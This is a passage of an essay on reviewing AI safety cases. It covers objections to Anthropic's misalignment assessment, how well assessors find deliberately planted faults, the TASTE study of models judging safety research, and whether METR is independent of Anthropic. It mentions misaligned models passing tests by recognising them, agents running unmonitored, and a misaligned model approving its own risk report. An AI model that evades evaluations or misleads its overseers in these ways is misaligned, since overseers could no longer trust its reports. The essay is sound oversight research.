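- Someone has seen a model behave in a severely misaligned way outside the assessment. This attacks the claim, and Anthropic could respond by searching its records of incidents.
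- The results come from an earlier version of the model. This attacks the evidence, and records of which version Anthropic tested could settle it.
- A misaligned model would have passed anyway, perhaps because it recognised the tests. This attacks the step from the evidence to the claim.

Anthropic could investigate how often assessors catch misaligned models by training some models to have hidden faults and giving them to assessors who don't know what the faults are. Suppose there was a 20% chance that a model was misaligned before the assessment, and the assessors never raise false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the assessors catch 95% of misaligned models, but only to about 9% if they catch 60%.

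Even a 95% score wouldn't fully resolve the objection. Code reviewers catch planted bugs more easily than real ones, and deliberately trained faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones. The reviewer should therefore record a smaller remaining doubt that the assessors might do worse on naturally occurring misalignment.

Goodenough and colleagues summarise the result by counting how many defeaters, or objections, have been eliminated. If Anthropic answered the first two objections but not the third, the score would be 2|3. This isn't a probability of 67%, because the remaining defeater could be trivial or could ruin the argument, and an unimaginative reviewer might list only a few defeaters that are easy to eliminate. The score also doesn't include defeaters that nobody thought of, just as a count of the bugs found in code review leaves out those that every reviewer missed.

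Assurance 2.0, a later method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, puts more emphasis on whether the remaining doubts matter. Assessors have to look actively for defeaters and keep the answered ones on record, so that later reviewers can see how the author dealt with them. Doubts may remain, but someone has to state them and justify accepting the risk. Under this standard, the safety case would have to include METR's objection that Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk, and Anthropic would have to answer it or explain why the decision was sound anyway.

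A careful reviewer who has only the report can often find gaps between its evidence and its claims, but will have a much harder time discovering that the evidence is wrong. That usually takes the original data or an interview with whoever produced it. METR could notice that the withheld examples didn't match the public picture of Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic had included them in the internal version.

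Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also points to the report's account of an episode in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. Such an exception is a defeater for any claim that assumes the safeguards are always in place. A developer could answer it by showing how the exception arose, how long it lasted and how the developer knows there aren't others.

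### Whether models could do the reviewing

Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude's approval shouldn't count for much, because it is no evidence of safety if a misaligned Claude would approve the report as readily as an aligned one. Claude's specific objections could still be useful, since people can check whether a premise has a gap without trusting Claude.

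Models would also need good judgement about safety research, which is hard to test because experts often disagree about it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test from cases where experts mostly agreed. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, and groups of four experienced safety researchers gave scores from 1 to 5 to proposals on the same question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

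Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%. Afterwards it was 68% for judgements they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with estimated human agreement of 77%.

To calculate the 77%, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal won. The two scores could come from different people, one of whom might be a harsher marker. When they counted only cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered just 50 of the 92 pairs.

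Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the many models tested, agreeing with the experts on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of 92. Random guessing would average 46, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so Fable 5 was slightly less than two standard deviations above chance. Taking the top score from many models also makes a lucky result more likely. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

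Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A reviewer with this bias might approve a safety case because it addresses every required heading, even if the argument under one heading is weak.

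Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably, and they think future models could close the gap with the experts.

All these scores measure agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which research was better. If the experts share a mistaken belief about what works, a model that shares it scores higher than one that doesn't. The test also leaves out the pairs on which experts were unsure or divided, where better judgement may be most valuable.

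The experts and models in *TASTE* may both have had too little time. A commenter on its LessWrong version estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used very few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web. METR's reviewers presumably spent much longer on Anthropic's argument.

Choosing the better of two proposals is also a different task from finding defeaters in a long argument. A model that is bad at judging research proposals might still notice that 400 tests cover only overdue books. A fairer test would give models assurance cases with known flaws, some obvious and some subtle, and measure how many flaws each one found and how many of its objections were wrong. Until then, the safest use for a model is to propose defeaters that people then check, as GiveWell's researchers check critiques.

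### Who the reviewer answers to

Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ signed off on the work without having read the reports. Its formal independence did no good because the company didn't challenge the case.

METR read Anthropic's argument and challenged it, but Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer, decided what METR could see and had the right to veto or redact the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing. That makes the published review more credible, but if a company can block publication, outsiders who see only favourable reviews don't know whether there were unfavourable ones.

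On 15 October Anthropic announced new terms, which give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports in a Japanese article, *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access*, that the company has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. The October review was published five days after the announcement but followed the old terms. METR also had better access in 2025, when it saw an unredacted draft, received written answers and interviewed staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

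METR has said it relies on donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits from them. Not taking payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a reviewer that wants to keep its access still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the new terms took effect, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but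 a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

These ties matter more for METR's best guess that the risk was low than for its specific objections, because readers can't check a guess the way they can check an objection. METR also criticised claims that Anthropic wanted to make, which is evidence that it isn't simply doing the company a favour. But friends who work in the same field may share assumptions without any wish to please each other, much as models from the same company tend to miss the same bugs.

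Better access hasn't made the evidence easier for outsiders to judge. METR's staff could share their main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

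That is a sensible compromise, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. A second reviewer, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR and given the same access, could check METR's conclusions.
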